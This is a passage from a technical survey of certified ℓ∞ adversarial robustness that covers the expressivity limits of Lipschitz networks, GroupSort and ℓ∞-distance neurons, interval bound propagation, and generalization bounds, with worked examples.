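Adding layers does not remove the loss either. Zhang and colleagues prove this for all non-constant symmetric Boolean functions, which take d bits and return one bit that depends only on how many of the inputs are 1. These functions include AND, majority and parity as well as OR. For each one, Theorem 3.5 gives a set of labelled bit vectors on which no standard Lipschitz network can achieve a certified radius above 1/(2d), regardless of its depth, its width or which 1-Lipschitz activations it uses.

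A different 1-Lipschitz classifier achieves a radius of 1/2 on the same data. It scores each class by the negative ℓ∞ distance from the input to the nearest example of that class. On every example, the correct class scores 0 and the other class scores −1, which gives a margin of 1.

The proof of the limit follows many pairs of inputs through the network together. For OR, take d pairs, each consisting of the all-zero vector and a vector with a single 1. Let Tⱼ be the total change in coordinate j over all the pairs. Each coordinate changes in only one pair, by 1, so every Tⱼ is 1. For a unit f with weights w, the changes in its output over all pairs (u, v) satisfy

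Σ |f(u) − f(v)| ≤ |w₁|T₁ + … + |w_d|T_d ≤ max Tⱼ

because the absolute weights sum to at most 1. The largest total therefore cannot grow from one layer to the next. At the output, each of the two class scores changes by at most 1 in total, so together they change by at most 2 over the d pairs. In at least one pair they change by no more than 2/d. The two inputs in that pair belong to different classes, and their margins add up to at most the combined change of the scores. One of the inputs thus has a margin of at most 1/d and a certified radius of at most 1/(2d). The maximum, by contrast, changes by 1 in every pair, which is a total of d.

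For other symmetric functions, Zhang and colleagues find a k such that going from k to k + 1 ones changes the answer. They then use all pairs of vectors with k and k + 1 ones that differ in one bit. By symmetry, each coordinate changes in exactly 1/d of the pairs, and the rest of the proof is the same.

The limit is exact, because a single layer that averages its inputs and applies a suitable zigzag activation reaches 1/(2d). For OR, the proof needs only the d + 1 vectors in the pairs above. For majority, it uses exponentially many, but d + 1 are enough to show a slightly weaker limit of 1/d.

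The theorem does not apply directly to MNIST, although most MNIST pixels are nearly black or white and Zhang and colleagues see it as an explanation for poor results there. The proof relies on inputs from different classes that differ in a single coordinate, while images of different digits differ in many pixels. If k pixels always switch from black to white together, their average changes by 1 and the radius is 1/2 again. How much a standard network loses on real images therefore depends on how often a few pixels decide the class.

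### Order statistics

The k-th order statistic of a vector is its k-th largest entry, so the maximum and minimum are both order statistics. If no entry changes by more than ε, the k-th largest entry also changes by at most ε, so every order statistic is 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm. On bit vectors, the k-th order statistic equals 1 exactly when at least k bits are 1. The maximum therefore extends OR to real numbers, and the minimum extends AND.

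Theorem 3.6 of Zhang and colleagues concerns how well a standard Lipschitz network can approximate these functions when all inputs lie between 0 and 1. For d ≥ 2 and any k, the network's output differs from the k-th largest entry by at least

1/2 − 1/(2d)

at some input. The proof uses the same pairs as before. In at least one pair the network's output changes by at most 1/d, while the order statistic changes by 1. The errors at the two inputs must then add up to at least 1 − 1/d, so one of them is at least half of that.

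A network that ignored its input and always returned 1/2 would never be wrong by more than 1/2. The unavoidable error is 1/4 for two inputs and 0.499 for 784, so in high dimensions a standard network can barely improve on this constant in the worst case. A linear function already attains the limit:

1/2 + (x₁ + … + x_d − k + 1/2)/d

These are worst-case errors. Zhang and colleagues also show that the error is at least 1/20 throughout a cube with sides of at least 1/10. In high dimensions, such a cube can be a tiny fraction of the input space, so the theorem does not rule out a good approximation on most inputs.

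### Activations or weights

Before these theorems, the main explanation for the weakness was gradient attenuation, which Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) studied in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*. As the gradient of a score passes backwards through a 1-Lipschitz network, no layer can increase its norm, so the score can be as steep as the Lipschitz bound permits only if every layer preserves the norm. ReLU passes the gradient on where its input is positive and blocks it elsewhere. It therefore preserves the norm only if every unit that receives a nonzero gradient is active, and in that case the network is linear.

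Their theorem covers all monotone activations, including the sigmoid. If a network with such activations and 2-norm-bounded weights has a gradient of norm 1 almost everywhere, it computes a linear function. Zhang and colleagues say the result extends to the ℓ∞ norm with some effort. Attenuation matters for certification because a flatter score tends to have smaller margins.

Anil and colleagues also observed the effect in training. They limited the Lipschitz constant of MNIST networks to 10 in the ℓ2 norm. The ReLU networks reached only about 8, while networks with the activation they proposed came much closer to the limit. In the worst case, about 10% of the ReLU units were active on every training image and so acted linearly on those images.

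A better activation can prevent attenuation, but attenuation is only part of the problem. The absolute value, for example, preserves the gradient norm because its slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero. *Approximation of Lipschitz Functions using Deep Spline Neural Networks* (Neumayer, Goujon and colleagues, 2022) proved that activations made of three straight pieces are as expressive as any other 1-Lipschitz activations that act on one coordinate at a time. Networks with these activations can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function of one variable, but it remained an open question whether the same was true for several variables.

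For the ℓ∞ norm, the theorem on order statistics settles the question in the negative, even for two variables. Its proof assumes nothing about the activations except that they are 1-Lipschitz. Zhang and colleagues therefore attribute the weakness to the affine layers, which cannot perform basic logical operations when their weights are bounded in this way. The maximum of two numbers illustrates the problem:

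max(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ + x₂)/2 + |x₁ − x₂|/2

One layer can compute both terms, since the absolute weights in each sum to 1. But adding the terms requires weights (1, 1), which sum to 2. Under the row condition, the next layer can only average the terms, which gives half the maximum. If x₁ is larger, the two terms have gradients (1/2, 1/2) and (1/2, −1/2), each with an ℓ1 norm of 1. Averaging cancels the second entries and leaves (1/2, 0), with a norm of 1/2. So an affine layer can shrink the gradient's norm even when every activation preserves it.

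### GroupSort and MaxMin

Anil and colleagues proposed GroupSort, an activation that divides a layer's outputs into groups and sorts each group. With groups of two, it is called MaxMin and returns the maximum and minimum of each pair. Sorting is 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm because every order statistic is. It also preserves the gradient norm, since it only rearranges entries. The limits for standard Lipschitz networks do not apply because GroupSort acts on several coordinates at once. A single MaxMin unit can compute the OR of two bits with the full radius of 1/2, and it can compute |x| from x and −x.

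Anil and colleagues proved that MaxMin networks with ‖W‖∞ ≤ 1 can approximate every ℓ∞ 1-Lipschitz function on a closed and bounded set, provided that they may be as large and deep as necessary. Their proof uses a variant of the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, a classical result on approximating continuous functions. It requires a family of 1-Lipschitz functions with two properties:

- For any two inputs and any two target values that differ by no more than the distance between the inputs, some function in the family takes those values there.
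- The maximum and the minimum of any two functions in the family also belong to it.

A single linear unit is enough for the first property, because it can select the coordinate in which the two inputs differ most. The second follows from running two networks side by side and applying MaxMin to their outputs. Combining their weight matrices into one block-diagonal matrix leaves the row sums unchanged, so the larger network still satisfies the bound. The result also covers networks with several outputs, because a function is 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm exactly when each of its outputs is.

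Training has to keep the weights within the bound, which Anil and colleagues do by projection. They replace each row that exceeds the limit with the closest row that satisfies it. The projection moves every weight in the row toward zero by the same amount, stopping at zero. For example, it turns (0.9, 0.5, 0.1) into (0.7, 0.3, 0). To find the right amount, the algorithm has to compare the weights within each row repeatedly as training changes them, which ordinary training doesn't need to do.

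### The depth of MaxMin networks

The approximation theorem does not limit the depth, and in its proof each additional maximum or minimum adds a layer. Networks without a Lipschitz constraint can approximate any continuous function with only two layers. Cohen, Huster and Cohen (2019), in *Universal Lipschitz Approximation in Bounded Depth Neural Networks*, noted that nobody had proved a comparable result for Lipschitz networks of any fixed depth. Tanielian and Biau (2020), in *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks*, analysed how GroupSort networks with groups of two represent piecewise linear functions, but the minimum depth for approximating all Lipschitz functions remained unknown.

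Zhang and colleagues obtained a lower limit by adapting the argument with pairs of inputs. An output of MaxMin depends on two weighted sums instead of one, so the largest total change can double at each MaxMin layer. A network with M layers has M − 1 of these, since the last layer is affine. By Theorem 3.9, its error in approximating any order statistic is at least

1/2 − 2^(M−2)/d

at some input, regardless of width. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, this error is 0.495 with four layers and 0.17 with ten. Eleven layers can compute the maximum exactly in the manner of a knockout tournament, in which every MaxMin layer halves the number of candidates. The other order statistics also need a depth of only order log d, as Zhang and colleagues show with a construction from the theory of sorting networks.

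Representing every Boolean function of d variables takes much more depth, at least of order d (Theorem 3.10). The main step of the proof is to show that if a MaxMin network represents a Boolean function exactly, then one of the same size does so with at most one nonzero weight, 1 or −1, in each row. Such a network is a circuit of NOT gates and two-input AND and OR gates. A circuit of depth M with one output has fewer than 2^(M+1) gates. Shannon showed in 1949 that most Boolean functions of d variables need on the order of 2^d/d gates, so the depth must be at least of order d. MaxMin networks can therefore approximate all 1-Lipschitz functions only if their depth grows at least in proportion to the number of inputs. About d + log₂ d layers are enough to represent every Boolean function.

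Most Boolean functions have no discernible pattern, and recognising an image is unlikely to require one of them, so the logarithmic limit for order statistics is probably more relevant to image classifiers. But according to Zhang and colleagues, earlier work used at most four MaxMin layers because deeper networks were hard to train. Two layers of ℓ∞-distance neurons can represent any order statistic or Boolean function exactly, although the layers may have to be very wide.

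GroupSort needs less depth with larger groups, but sorting them takes more computation, and Anil and colleagues found that networks that sort a whole layer were often harder to train. Both depth and larger groups helped when they trained networks with 2-norm-bounded weights to approximate a cone with slope 1, using an objective whose best possible value is 1. With 512 inputs, ReLU networks reached 0.46 with three layers and 0.49 with seven. MaxMin networks reached 0.72 with three layers and 0.88 with seven, and networks that sort the whole layer reached 1.00 at both depths.

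### GroupSort on MNIST

In the MNIST comparison by Zhang and colleagues, the MaxMin network has 79.0% certified accuracy at ε = 0.1 but only 2.0% at ε = 0.3. Interval bound propagation, applied to an ordinary network, reaches 97.25% and 91.79% at the same values of ε.

The result at 0.3 is poor mainly because the network itself is not robust there, rather than because the certificates are loose. Its PGD accuracy is only 34.0%, and no certification method could raise its certified accuracy above that. At 0.1, its PGD accuracy is 84.0%, so the certificates capture most of the robustness that the network could have.

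Zhang and colleagues attribute the result to the limited expressive power of shallow MaxMin networks. The accuracies fit this explanation, but poor training could also have produced them. One possible problem is the loss function. Anil and colleagues trained MNIST networks with a Lipschitz constant of K = 1000 and a hinge loss, which falls to zero once an example's margin reaches a chosen threshold. For ε = 0.3, they set the threshold to 0.3K, but a margin of 0.3K certifies a radius of only 0.15. Certifying a radius of 0.3 requires a margin above 0.6K.

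The paper by Anil and colleagues certifies a prediction when its margin exceeds Kε/2, a threshold that is too low by a factor of four. If the network in the later comparison was trained toward the same target, part of its failure at ε = 0.3 would come from the loss function rather than the architecture. In the paper's own experiments, MaxMin networks still had higher clean accuracy and larger margins than ReLU networks under the same constraint.

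### Networks outside these limits

The impossibility theorems do not extend to the ℓ2 norm. There, ordinary layers can compute the maximum of two numbers without any loss:

max(x₁, x₂) = (1/√2) · (x₁ + x₂)/√2 + (1/√2) · |x₁ − x₂|/√2

The first layer computes (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2, an orthogonal transformation, and the final weights (1/√2, 1/√2) have Euclidean length 1. Anil and colleagues show that under a 2-norm bound, the absolute value is as expressive as MaxMin. They could not prove that MaxMin networks with such weights approximate every ℓ2 1-Lipschitz function, because placing two networks side by side can increase the largest singular value. In 2026, Brau and colleagues noted that the ℓ∞ proof still does not extend directly to ℓ2.

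The theorems also assume that the Lipschitz bound comes from multiplying the constants of separate layers. Huster and colleagues examined a method that bounds two ReLU layers together. For each set of active hidden units, the two layers form a linear function, and the largest Lipschitz constant among these functions is a valid bound. For the network that computes |x|, the possible slopes are 0, 1 and −1, so the bound is 1 instead of 2. Penalising this joint bound on MNIST gave better certificates than penalising the product of the layer norms. However, the number of possible sets doubles with each added hidden unit, so in practice the method replaces the exact maximum with an upper bound from semidefinite programming. The method also includes sets of active units that no input can produce, which makes the bound loose for functions that oscillate.

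Residual networks, which add the input of a layer to its output, can avoid the problem in a similar way. For example, x + 2·ReLU(−x) equals |x| and has a Lipschitz constant of 1, although adding the constants of its two terms gives 3. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb, 2025) proves that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output. Zhang and colleagues expect that their theorems don't apply to networks with tighter bounds, but that certifying such networks takes more computation than certifying a stack of 1-Lipschitz layers.

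Layers with bounded ∞-norms are still used for control tasks, where inputs usually have far fewer dimensions than images. Wu, Jin and colleagues (*Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization*, 2025) train networks to imitate an expert controller and use the Lipschitz constant to limit how much reward the networks can lose through observation errors. They rescale each weight matrix to a trainable ∞-norm and penalise the product of these norms if it exceeds a target. They test on CartPole (4 inputs) and the simulated robots Hopper (11), Walker2d (17) and Humanoid (376), and report that the constraint did not noticeably reduce performance. The first three tasks have so few inputs that even a loss proportional to d would be modest. Humanoid has about half as many inputs as an MNIST image, but imitating a controller does not require separating classes that differ in a single coordinate.

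## The ℓ∞-distance neuron and what its networks can represent

An ordinary neuron adds up its weighted inputs, and that sum is what limits standard Lipschitz networks in the ℓ∞ norm. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certifying ℓ∞ Robustness using Neural Networks with ℓ∞-dist Neurons*, replaced the sum with a distance. Their neuron has a weight vector w and a bias b, and it outputs

u(x) = ‖x − w‖∞ + b = max |xᵢ − wᵢ| + b

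The output depends on the coordinate in which x and w differ most. A small output means the input closely matches the weights. The neuron needs no separate activation, because the absolute value and the maximum already make it nonlinear. An ℓ∞-distance network consists of layers of these neurons, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its input.

For w = (0.2, 0.9), b = 0 and x = (0.5, 0.4), the coordinates of x and w differ by 0.3 and 0.5, so the neuron outputs the larger of the two, 0.5. If an attacker can move each coordinate of x by up to 0.1, the first difference can lie anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4 and the second from 0.4 to 0.6. The output then stays between 0.4 and 0.6, so it changes by at most 0.1, the same limit as for each input coordinate. If only the first coordinate of x changes, it can take any value from 0 to 0.7 without affecting the output.

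### Why a stack of these neurons is 1-Lipschitz

The proof for one neuron is the triangle inequality. The distance from x to w is at most the distance from x to x′ plus the distance from x′ to w, so

u(x) − u(x′) = ‖x − w‖∞ − ‖x′ − w‖∞ ≤ ‖x − x′‖∞

Exchanging x and x′ gives the same bound in the other direction. The ℓ∞ norm of the change in a layer's output is the largest change in any single neuron, so the same bound holds for a layer with any number of neurons. Because Lipschitz constants multiply across layers, the network is 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm at any depth. The argument doesn't require each neuron to be connected to every input, so it also covers convolutional layers, where each neuron is connected only to a small patch.

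With other distances, a layer can fail to be 1-Lipschitz even when each of its neurons is. A neuron that computes ‖x − w‖₂ is 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ2 norm. If a layer has n identical copies of it and the input moves directly away from w by ε, every output rises by ε, so the vector of outputs moves by ε√n in the ℓ2 norm. With 5,120 neurons, the width that Zhang and colleagues use, one layer can magnify a perturbation about 72 times. For ℓ1 distances, the factor is 5,120. AdderNet, which other researchers built from ℓ1-distance neurons to avoid multiplications, therefore has no comparable guarantee even against ℓ1 perturbations.

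The weights of an ℓ∞-distance neuron can be any real numbers, so training needs no projection step to keep them within a bound, and certification needs no estimate of a matrix norm. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues suspected that the projection was the main reason GroupSort networks did so much worse on MNIST. They later turned to the shallowness of MaxMin networks as the explanation.

The group's papers differ in how they turn the last layer into class scores. In 2021, the scores were the negatives of the last layer's outputs, so the class with the smallest distance won. In 2022, Zhang and colleagues dropped the minus sign. From here on, the score of a class is the output of its last-layer neuron, and the highest score wins. The choice does not affect the Lipschitz constant or the size of the margins, and one extra layer can convert between the two conventions because a distance neuron can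 negate its input.

Almost everywhere, the gradient of an ℓ∞-distance neuron has a single nonzero entry, 1 or −1, at the coordinate where the input and the weight vector differ most. The gradient of a deep network's output has the same form, because each neuron outputs one of its inputs, up to sign and a constant. Near almost any image, a class score therefore equals plus or minus one pixel value, plus a constant. Its gradient has an ℓ1 norm of exactly 1, so the attenuation that affects ReLU networks cannot occur. But sparse gradients make these networks hard to train.

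### Large weights turn neurons into gates

A distance neuron can output one of its inputs unchanged and ignore the rest. Suppose all inputs lie between −C and C, the weight on xⱼ is −2C, and every other weight is 0. The absolute difference in coordinate j is then xⱼ + 2C, which is at least C, while no other difference exceeds C. The maximum is therefore xⱼ + 2C, and adding a bias of −2C gives xⱼ. For example, with j = 1, C = 1 and inputs (0.3, 0.8, 0.6), the differences are 2.3, 0.8 and 0.6, and the neuron outputs 2.3 − 2 = 0.3.

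Other choices give other operations. In each case the bias is −2C and the weights on all remaining inputs are 0.

| Output | Weight on xⱼ | Weight on xₖ |
|---|---|---|
| xⱼ | −2C | 0 |
| −xⱼ | 2C | 0 |
| max(xⱼ, xₖ) | −2C | −2C |
| max(xⱼ, −xₖ) | −2C | 2C |

Adding a constant c to a weight of 2C turns −xₖ into c − xₖ, so a neuron can compare shifted inputs. A single neuron can compute the maximum of any number of inputs exactly, while standard Lipschitz networks approximate this function badly. Weights of this size would multiply the Lipschitz constant in an affine layer, but in a distance neuron they only determine which input gives the maximum.

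### Two layers for any Boolean function

The maximum of a set of bits is their logical OR. An ℓ∞-distance neuron can also compute the OR when some of the bits are negated. In *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, Zhang and colleagues use a weight of −1 for a bit, 2 for a negated bit, 1/2 for a bit to ignore, and a bias of −1. A bit differs from its weight by 2 if it meets its condition, which is to be 1, or 0 if negated, and by 1 if it doesn't. Ignored bits differ by only 1/2, so they don't affect the maximum. Adding the bias to the largest difference gives 1 if at least one condition holds and 0 otherwise.

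Theorem 3.8 of that paper shows that two layers of such neurons can represent every Boolean function. The proof starts from the disjunctive normal form, a standard way to write a Boolean function as an OR of ANDs. For exclusive or, which is 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1, this form is

(x₁ AND NOT x₂) OR (NOT x₁ AND x₂)

A distance neuron has no direct way to compute AND. But by De Morgan's law, an AND is the negation of an OR of negated terms, so the first layer can compute the negation of each bracket:

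h₁ = NOT x₁ OR x₂,  with weights (2, −1)

h₂ = x₁ OR NOT x₂,  with weights (−1, 2)

The output neuron then computes NOT h₁ OR NOT h₂, with weights (2, 2).

| x₁, x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Because the network is 1-Lipschitz, a threshold of 1/2 on its output gives each of the four inputs a certified radius of 1/2. Standard Lipschitz networks can certify a radius of at most 1/4 on this function.

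Order statistics have a similar form. The k-th largest entry of a vector is the largest value v for which some k entries are all at least v, so

x₍ₖ₎ = max over all groups of k entries of (the minimum of the group)

For example, the second largest of three numbers is the maximum of min(x₁, x₂), min(x₁, x₃) and min(x₂, x₃). The first layer computes the negative of each minimum, which is the maximum of the negated entries. The second layer negates these results and takes their maximum.

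The drawback of this construction is its width, because it has one hidden neuron for every group of k entries. For the median of 784 pixels, that is about 10²³⁴ neurons. Some Boolean functions cause the same problem. For example, no disjunctive normal form with a polynomial number of terms can even approximate the majority function. Zhang and colleagues point out that a deeper ℓ∞-distance network can sort its inputs and find the median with only polynomially many neurons. Two layers are enough in principle, but many functions need a deeper network to keep the size practical.

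### Approximating every 1-Lipschitz function

Zhang and colleagues had already proved a more general result in 2021. For any function f that is 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm, any bounded set of inputs, and any ε > 0, some ℓ∞-distance network stays within ε of f everywhere on the set (Theorem 4.1). If f has d inputs, the network needs at most d + 2 neurons per layer.

Earlier proofs of this kind for ReLU networks add up many small bumps, one for each point of a grid. A sum of bumps can be much steeper than any one of them, so it would break the Lipschitz bound. Zhang and colleagues take a maximum instead. At each grid point z they place a pyramid with its peak on the graph of f:

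f(z) − ‖x − z‖∞

The function f cannot fall faster than the sides of a pyramid, so no pyramid rises above f. If the grid spacing is ε, every x lies within ε/2 of some grid point z. Between z and x, f rises by at most ε/2 and the pyramid centered at z falls by at most ε/2. That pyramid is therefore at most ε below f at x, so the maximum of all the pyramids approximates f to within ε.

This maximum can be built with d + 2 neurons per layer. In each layer, d neurons copy the input, one adds up the distance to the current grid point coordinate by coordinate, and another keeps the highest pyramid value so far. For MNIST, this takes only 786 neurons per layer, but the network is very deep because every grid point needs its own layers. A grid with a spacing of 0.1 on 784 pixels has 11⁷⁸⁴ points, or about 10⁸¹⁶. The theorem rules out a fundamental obstacle like the one that limits standard Lipschitz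 networks, but it gives no reason to expect a good approximation from a network that fits on a computer.

The approximation result also covers only the values of f, not its slopes. A score locally depends on a single pixel, so an ℓ∞-distance network can only approximate the average of two pixels with a fine zigzag, whereas an affine layer can compute it exactly.

### A network that certifies its whole training set

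A classifier only needs a large margin on the relevant images, which takes far fewer neurons than approximating a given function everywhere. In *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets*, Zhang and colleagues replace the grid with the training examples.

Theorem 3.2 assumes that the dataset is r-separated, meaning that any two examples from different classes lie more than 2r apart in the ℓ∞ norm. Without enough separation, no classifier could succeed, because two examples with different labels would share a perturbed image. Huster and colleagues had already used cones to show that separation is sufficient for some Lipschitz function to succeed. The theorem shows that for any r-separated dataset with n examples, some two-layer ℓ∞-distance network with n hidden neurons also succeeds, classifying every example correctly with a certified radius of at least r.

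The weights of hidden neuron i are simply the i-th training example xᵢ, and its bias is 0. The hidden layer therefore outputs the distance from the input to every example. The output neuron for class j has weight C on the hidden neurons that belong to its class, weight 0 on the others, and bias −C. If C is large enough, the differences C − ‖x − xᵢ‖∞ for its own class exceed all the others, and the neuron outputs

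score of class j = −(distance from x to the nearest example of class j)

For pixels between 0 and 1, no distance exceeds 1, so C = 2 is enough. This is the same nearest-neighbour classifier that reaches a radius of 1/2 on bit vectors. On a training example, the correct class scores 0 and every other class scores below −2r, so half the margin is more than r.

Suppose the dataset has two examples from different classes, each with two pixels, A = (0.2, 0.9) and B = (0.8, 0.5). The ℓ∞ distance between them is 0.6. With C = 2, the output neurons have weights (2, 0) and (0, 2).

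| Input | Distance to A | Distance to B | Score of A's class | Score of B's class | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (0.2, 0.9) | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.6 | 0.3 |
| B = (0.8, 0.5) | 0.6 | 0 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| (0.5, 0.4) | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.5 | −0.3 | 0.1 |

No classifier could certify a radius above 0.3 for both A and B, because the point halfway between them is 0.3 from each. The network assigns the new third input to B's class with a radius of 0.1.

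In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) found that the two closest training images from different classes are 0.737 apart on MNIST and 0.212 apart on CIFAR-10. Halving these distances gives r = 0.369 and r = 0.106. MNIST at ε = 0.3 is therefore fairly close to the limit, while on CIFAR-10 r is more than three times ε = 8/255, or about 0.031. The distances are smaller than those Huster and colleagues found for 95% of images because they are minimums over all pairs.

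SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, passes only after cleaning. One image appears more than once with different labels, so no classifier can be right about both copies. After removing the duplicates and one very noisy image, Yang and colleagues found a minimum distance of 0.094, which is still enough for ε = 8/255.

The nearest-neighbour network would need 50,000 hidden neurons for CIFAR-10, about ten times the width of the layers that Zhang and colleagues train in practice. A deeper version spreads the work over L layers, with at most

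⌈n/(L − 1)⌉ + K + 2d

neurons in each hidden layer, where K is the number of classes. Each layer computes the distances to one batch of examples, K neurons keep the best score so far for each class, and 2d neurons carry two copies of the input. The second copy is necessary because a neuron that has to ignore some inputs must use large weights on the others. With a large weight, an absolute difference |xₖ − wₖ| reduces to one of its two signs, so the neuron needs xₖ twice to cover both. Six layers for CIFAR-10 would have up to 16,154 neurons each, roughly three times the practical width.

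Zhang and colleagues conclude that a bound on the global Lipschitz constant is enough for certification. Huster and colleagues, among others, had suggested that certificates would need the smaller slopes near each image, which take a lot of computation to find.

### A comparison with interval bound propagation

Zhang and colleagues also contrast their theorem with a negative result about interval bound propagation (IBP). Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, studied a dataset of three points on a line, with −2 and 2 in one class and 0 in the other. A classifier with a single output f should make f positive around 0 and negative around −2 and 2. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so the largest possible robustness radius is 1. The nearest-neighbour network gives each point a margin of 2 and certifies every radius below 1.

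No ReLU network of any size or architecture can match this under IBP, because IBP fails to certify one of the three points at some radius below 1 (Corollary 5.12). The proof is by contradiction. If IBP succeeded at every radius below 1, f would be positive between −1 and 1 and negative just outside, so f(−1) = f(1) = 0 by continuity. By the paper's central theorem, if a ReLU network has the same output at two points, the IBP bounds for some interval strictly between them include that output. So some interval [a, b] inside (−1, 1) has IBP bounds that include 0, although f is positive on all of it. At some radius below 1, the interval around the middle point contains [a, b], so its IBP bounds also include 0 and IBP cannot certify that point.

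The network itself may be perfectly robust. An example is

f(x) = 0.1 − ReLU(x − 0.9) − ReLU(−x − 0.9)

which is positive exactly when x lies between −1 and 1. For a radius of 0.9 around 0, both ReLU terms are 0 and IBP gives the exact value, 0.1. It also certifies −2 and 2 at this radius. For a radius of 0.95 around 0, each ReLU term can reach 0.05. They cannot do so for the same x, but IBP subtracts both, arrives at a lower bound of 0 and fails.

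This example also shows that the limit is narrow. Replacing 0.9 with 0.99 and 0.1 with 0.01 raises the radius at which IBP fails from 0.95 to 0.995, and further changes bring it as close to 1 as desired. So for each radius below 1, some ReLU network passes the IBP test on all three points. One ℓ∞-distance network passes at all of these radii, which no single ReLU network can do. Zhang and colleagues describe the result as showing that IBP cannot achieve perfect certified accuracy on an r-separated dataset at ε = r. But their definition of r-separated requires distances of more than 2r, so the three points are r-separated only for r below 1, and a suitable ReLU network exists for each such r.

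At a fixed radius, Mirman and colleagues prove a limit only for networks with one hidden layer. They place points with alternating labels at 2, 4, 6 and so on, and require the network to output exactly 1 or −1 at each point. For a radius α of at most 1, IBP cannot certify such a network on ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more points. At a radius of 0.5, half the maximum, IBP already fails with nine points. This limit does not apply to deeper networks. As Mirman and colleagues acknowledge, earlier work had proved that ReLU networks can approximate continuous functions with nearly exact IBP bounds. Some ReLU network, possibly an enormous one, would therefore allow IBP to certify all CIFAR-10 training images at 8/255, which is below half the separation, about 27/255. So the impossibility result cannot explain why IBP-trained networks do poorly at that radius.

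The difference also comes more from the neurons than from the certification method. The theorem depends on monotone activations such as ReLU. With the absolute value as activation, f(x) = 1 − |x| takes a single hidden unit, and IBP certifies all three points at every radius below 1. In preliminary experiments by Mirman and colleagues, however, such activations did not make networks easier to train or certify. IBP would work well on an ℓ∞-distance network too. If every input to a neuron stays within ε of its original value, so does every difference |xᵢ − wᵢ|, and so does their maximum. The intervals therefore never extend more than ε on either side, so IBP would certify at least every radius that the margin does.

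### From training images to new ones

Perfect certified accuracy on the training set does not guarantee accuracy on the test set. The nearest-neighbour network stores every training example with its label, so it would be just as accurate on the training set if the labels were shuffled, provided that no two images lie too close together. A network trained on shuffled labels cannot predict the labels of new images.

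For a new image, the score of a class depends on the nearest training image of that class, which may be far away. The certified radius is half the difference between the distances to the two nearest classes. In the example with two points, the network assigns the input (0.5, 0.4) to B's class and certifies that answer, even if the input belongs to A's class.

Yang and colleagues found that test images are also at least 0.812 away from training images of other classes on MNIST, and at least 0.220 away on CIFAR-10. The test images therefore do not contradict the training labels at the usual values of ε, but they may still be far from training images of their own class, and a nearest-neighbour classifier requires them to be close. Yang and colleagues prove that a perfectly robust classifier exists for separated classes, but it measures distances to all possible images of each class. The nearest-neighbour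 classifier matches it only as the number of examples goes to infinity.

Yang and colleagues also measured the gap between training and test robustness in conventional networks. After adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.031, a network withstood a ten-step PGD attack on about 93% of training images but only 43.5% of test images. They attribute much of this gap to the training methods. With TRADES, a related method, dropout (switching off random units during training) reduced the gap from 43 to 26 percentage points and raised test accuracy under attack from 48.6% to 52.3%. These results don't certify robustness, but they show that robustness on training images can fail to carry over to test images even when the classes are well separated.

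Zhang and colleagues address new images with a bound on the robust test error, the probability that a perturbation of size up to r makes the network misclassify a random new image. Their Theorem 4.2 applies to two classes with labels y = 1 and y = −1 and a network g with one output, whose sign gives the class. The network has L layers of width W, where W is at least the number of inputs, and n training examples. With probability at least 1 − 2e^(−2t²) over the choice of examples, the robust test error is at most

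share of training examples with y·g(x) ≤ r + δ  +  Õ( L·W² / (δ√n) )  +  √( log log₂(2/δ) / n )  +  t/√n

for every r > 0 and every δ between 0 and 1. The symbol Õ hides constants and logarithmic factors. The bound holds for all networks of the given size at once, including whichever one training finds.

The proof starts from the Lipschitz property. If y·g(x) exceeds r on an image, no perturbation of size r can change the sign of g, so the robust test error is at most the share of new images with y·g(x) ≤ r. A classical margin bound then relates this share to the share of training examples with y·g(x) ≤ r + δ, plus a penalty for the richness of the family of networks. To calculate the penalty, Zhang and colleagues replace each distance neuron with a small ReLU network and apply a known bound on the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of functions can label in every possible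 way.

If training produces large margins with a network that is small relative to the amount of data, the bound guarantees robustness on new images. It also shrinks faster with the number of examples n than earlier bounds for arbitrary Lipschitz functions, which shrink like n^(−1/d). Halving those bounds takes 2^d times as many examples, while halving L·W²/(δ√n) takes four times as many. W has to be at least d, so the size term grows at least as fast as d², although Zhang and colleagues describe their bound as independent of the input dimension.

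For networks of practical size, the bound is vacuous. The CIFAR-10 network in the 2021 paper has six layers and a width of 5,120. With n = 50,000 and δ = 1, the most favourable value, L·W²/√n is about 700,000 before constants and logarithms, while an error rate can't exceed 1. Reducing this term to 1 would take about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ training images. For the nearest-neighbour network, whose width equals the number of examples, the term grows like n^1.5, so more data makes the bound weaker, as expected for a network that can fit any labels. The two theorems therefore never apply usefully to the same network, since one guarantees perfect certificates on the training set for a network as wide as the dataset, and the other guarantees generalization only for far narrower networks.

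## Why ℓ∞-distance networks are hard to train, and the first recipe that worked

Training may fail to find a network with large certificates even when one exists. When Zhang and colleagues trained a six-layer ℓ∞-distance network on CIFAR-10 by following the gradient of the ℓ∞ distance directly, it classified 28.21% of test images correctly and certified 7.02% at ε = 8/255. The certified figure is below the 10% that a classifier would get by labeling every image "cat". The training recipe in their 2021 paper raised the certified accuracy of the same architecture to 33.30%.

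### The loss and the network

A 1-Lipschitz network certifies an image at ε if its margin exceeds 2ε. Training therefore only has to produce large margins on unchanged images, without attacks or interval bounds. Zhang and colleagues use the multi-class hinge loss, averaged over the training images:

loss = max(θ − margin, 0)

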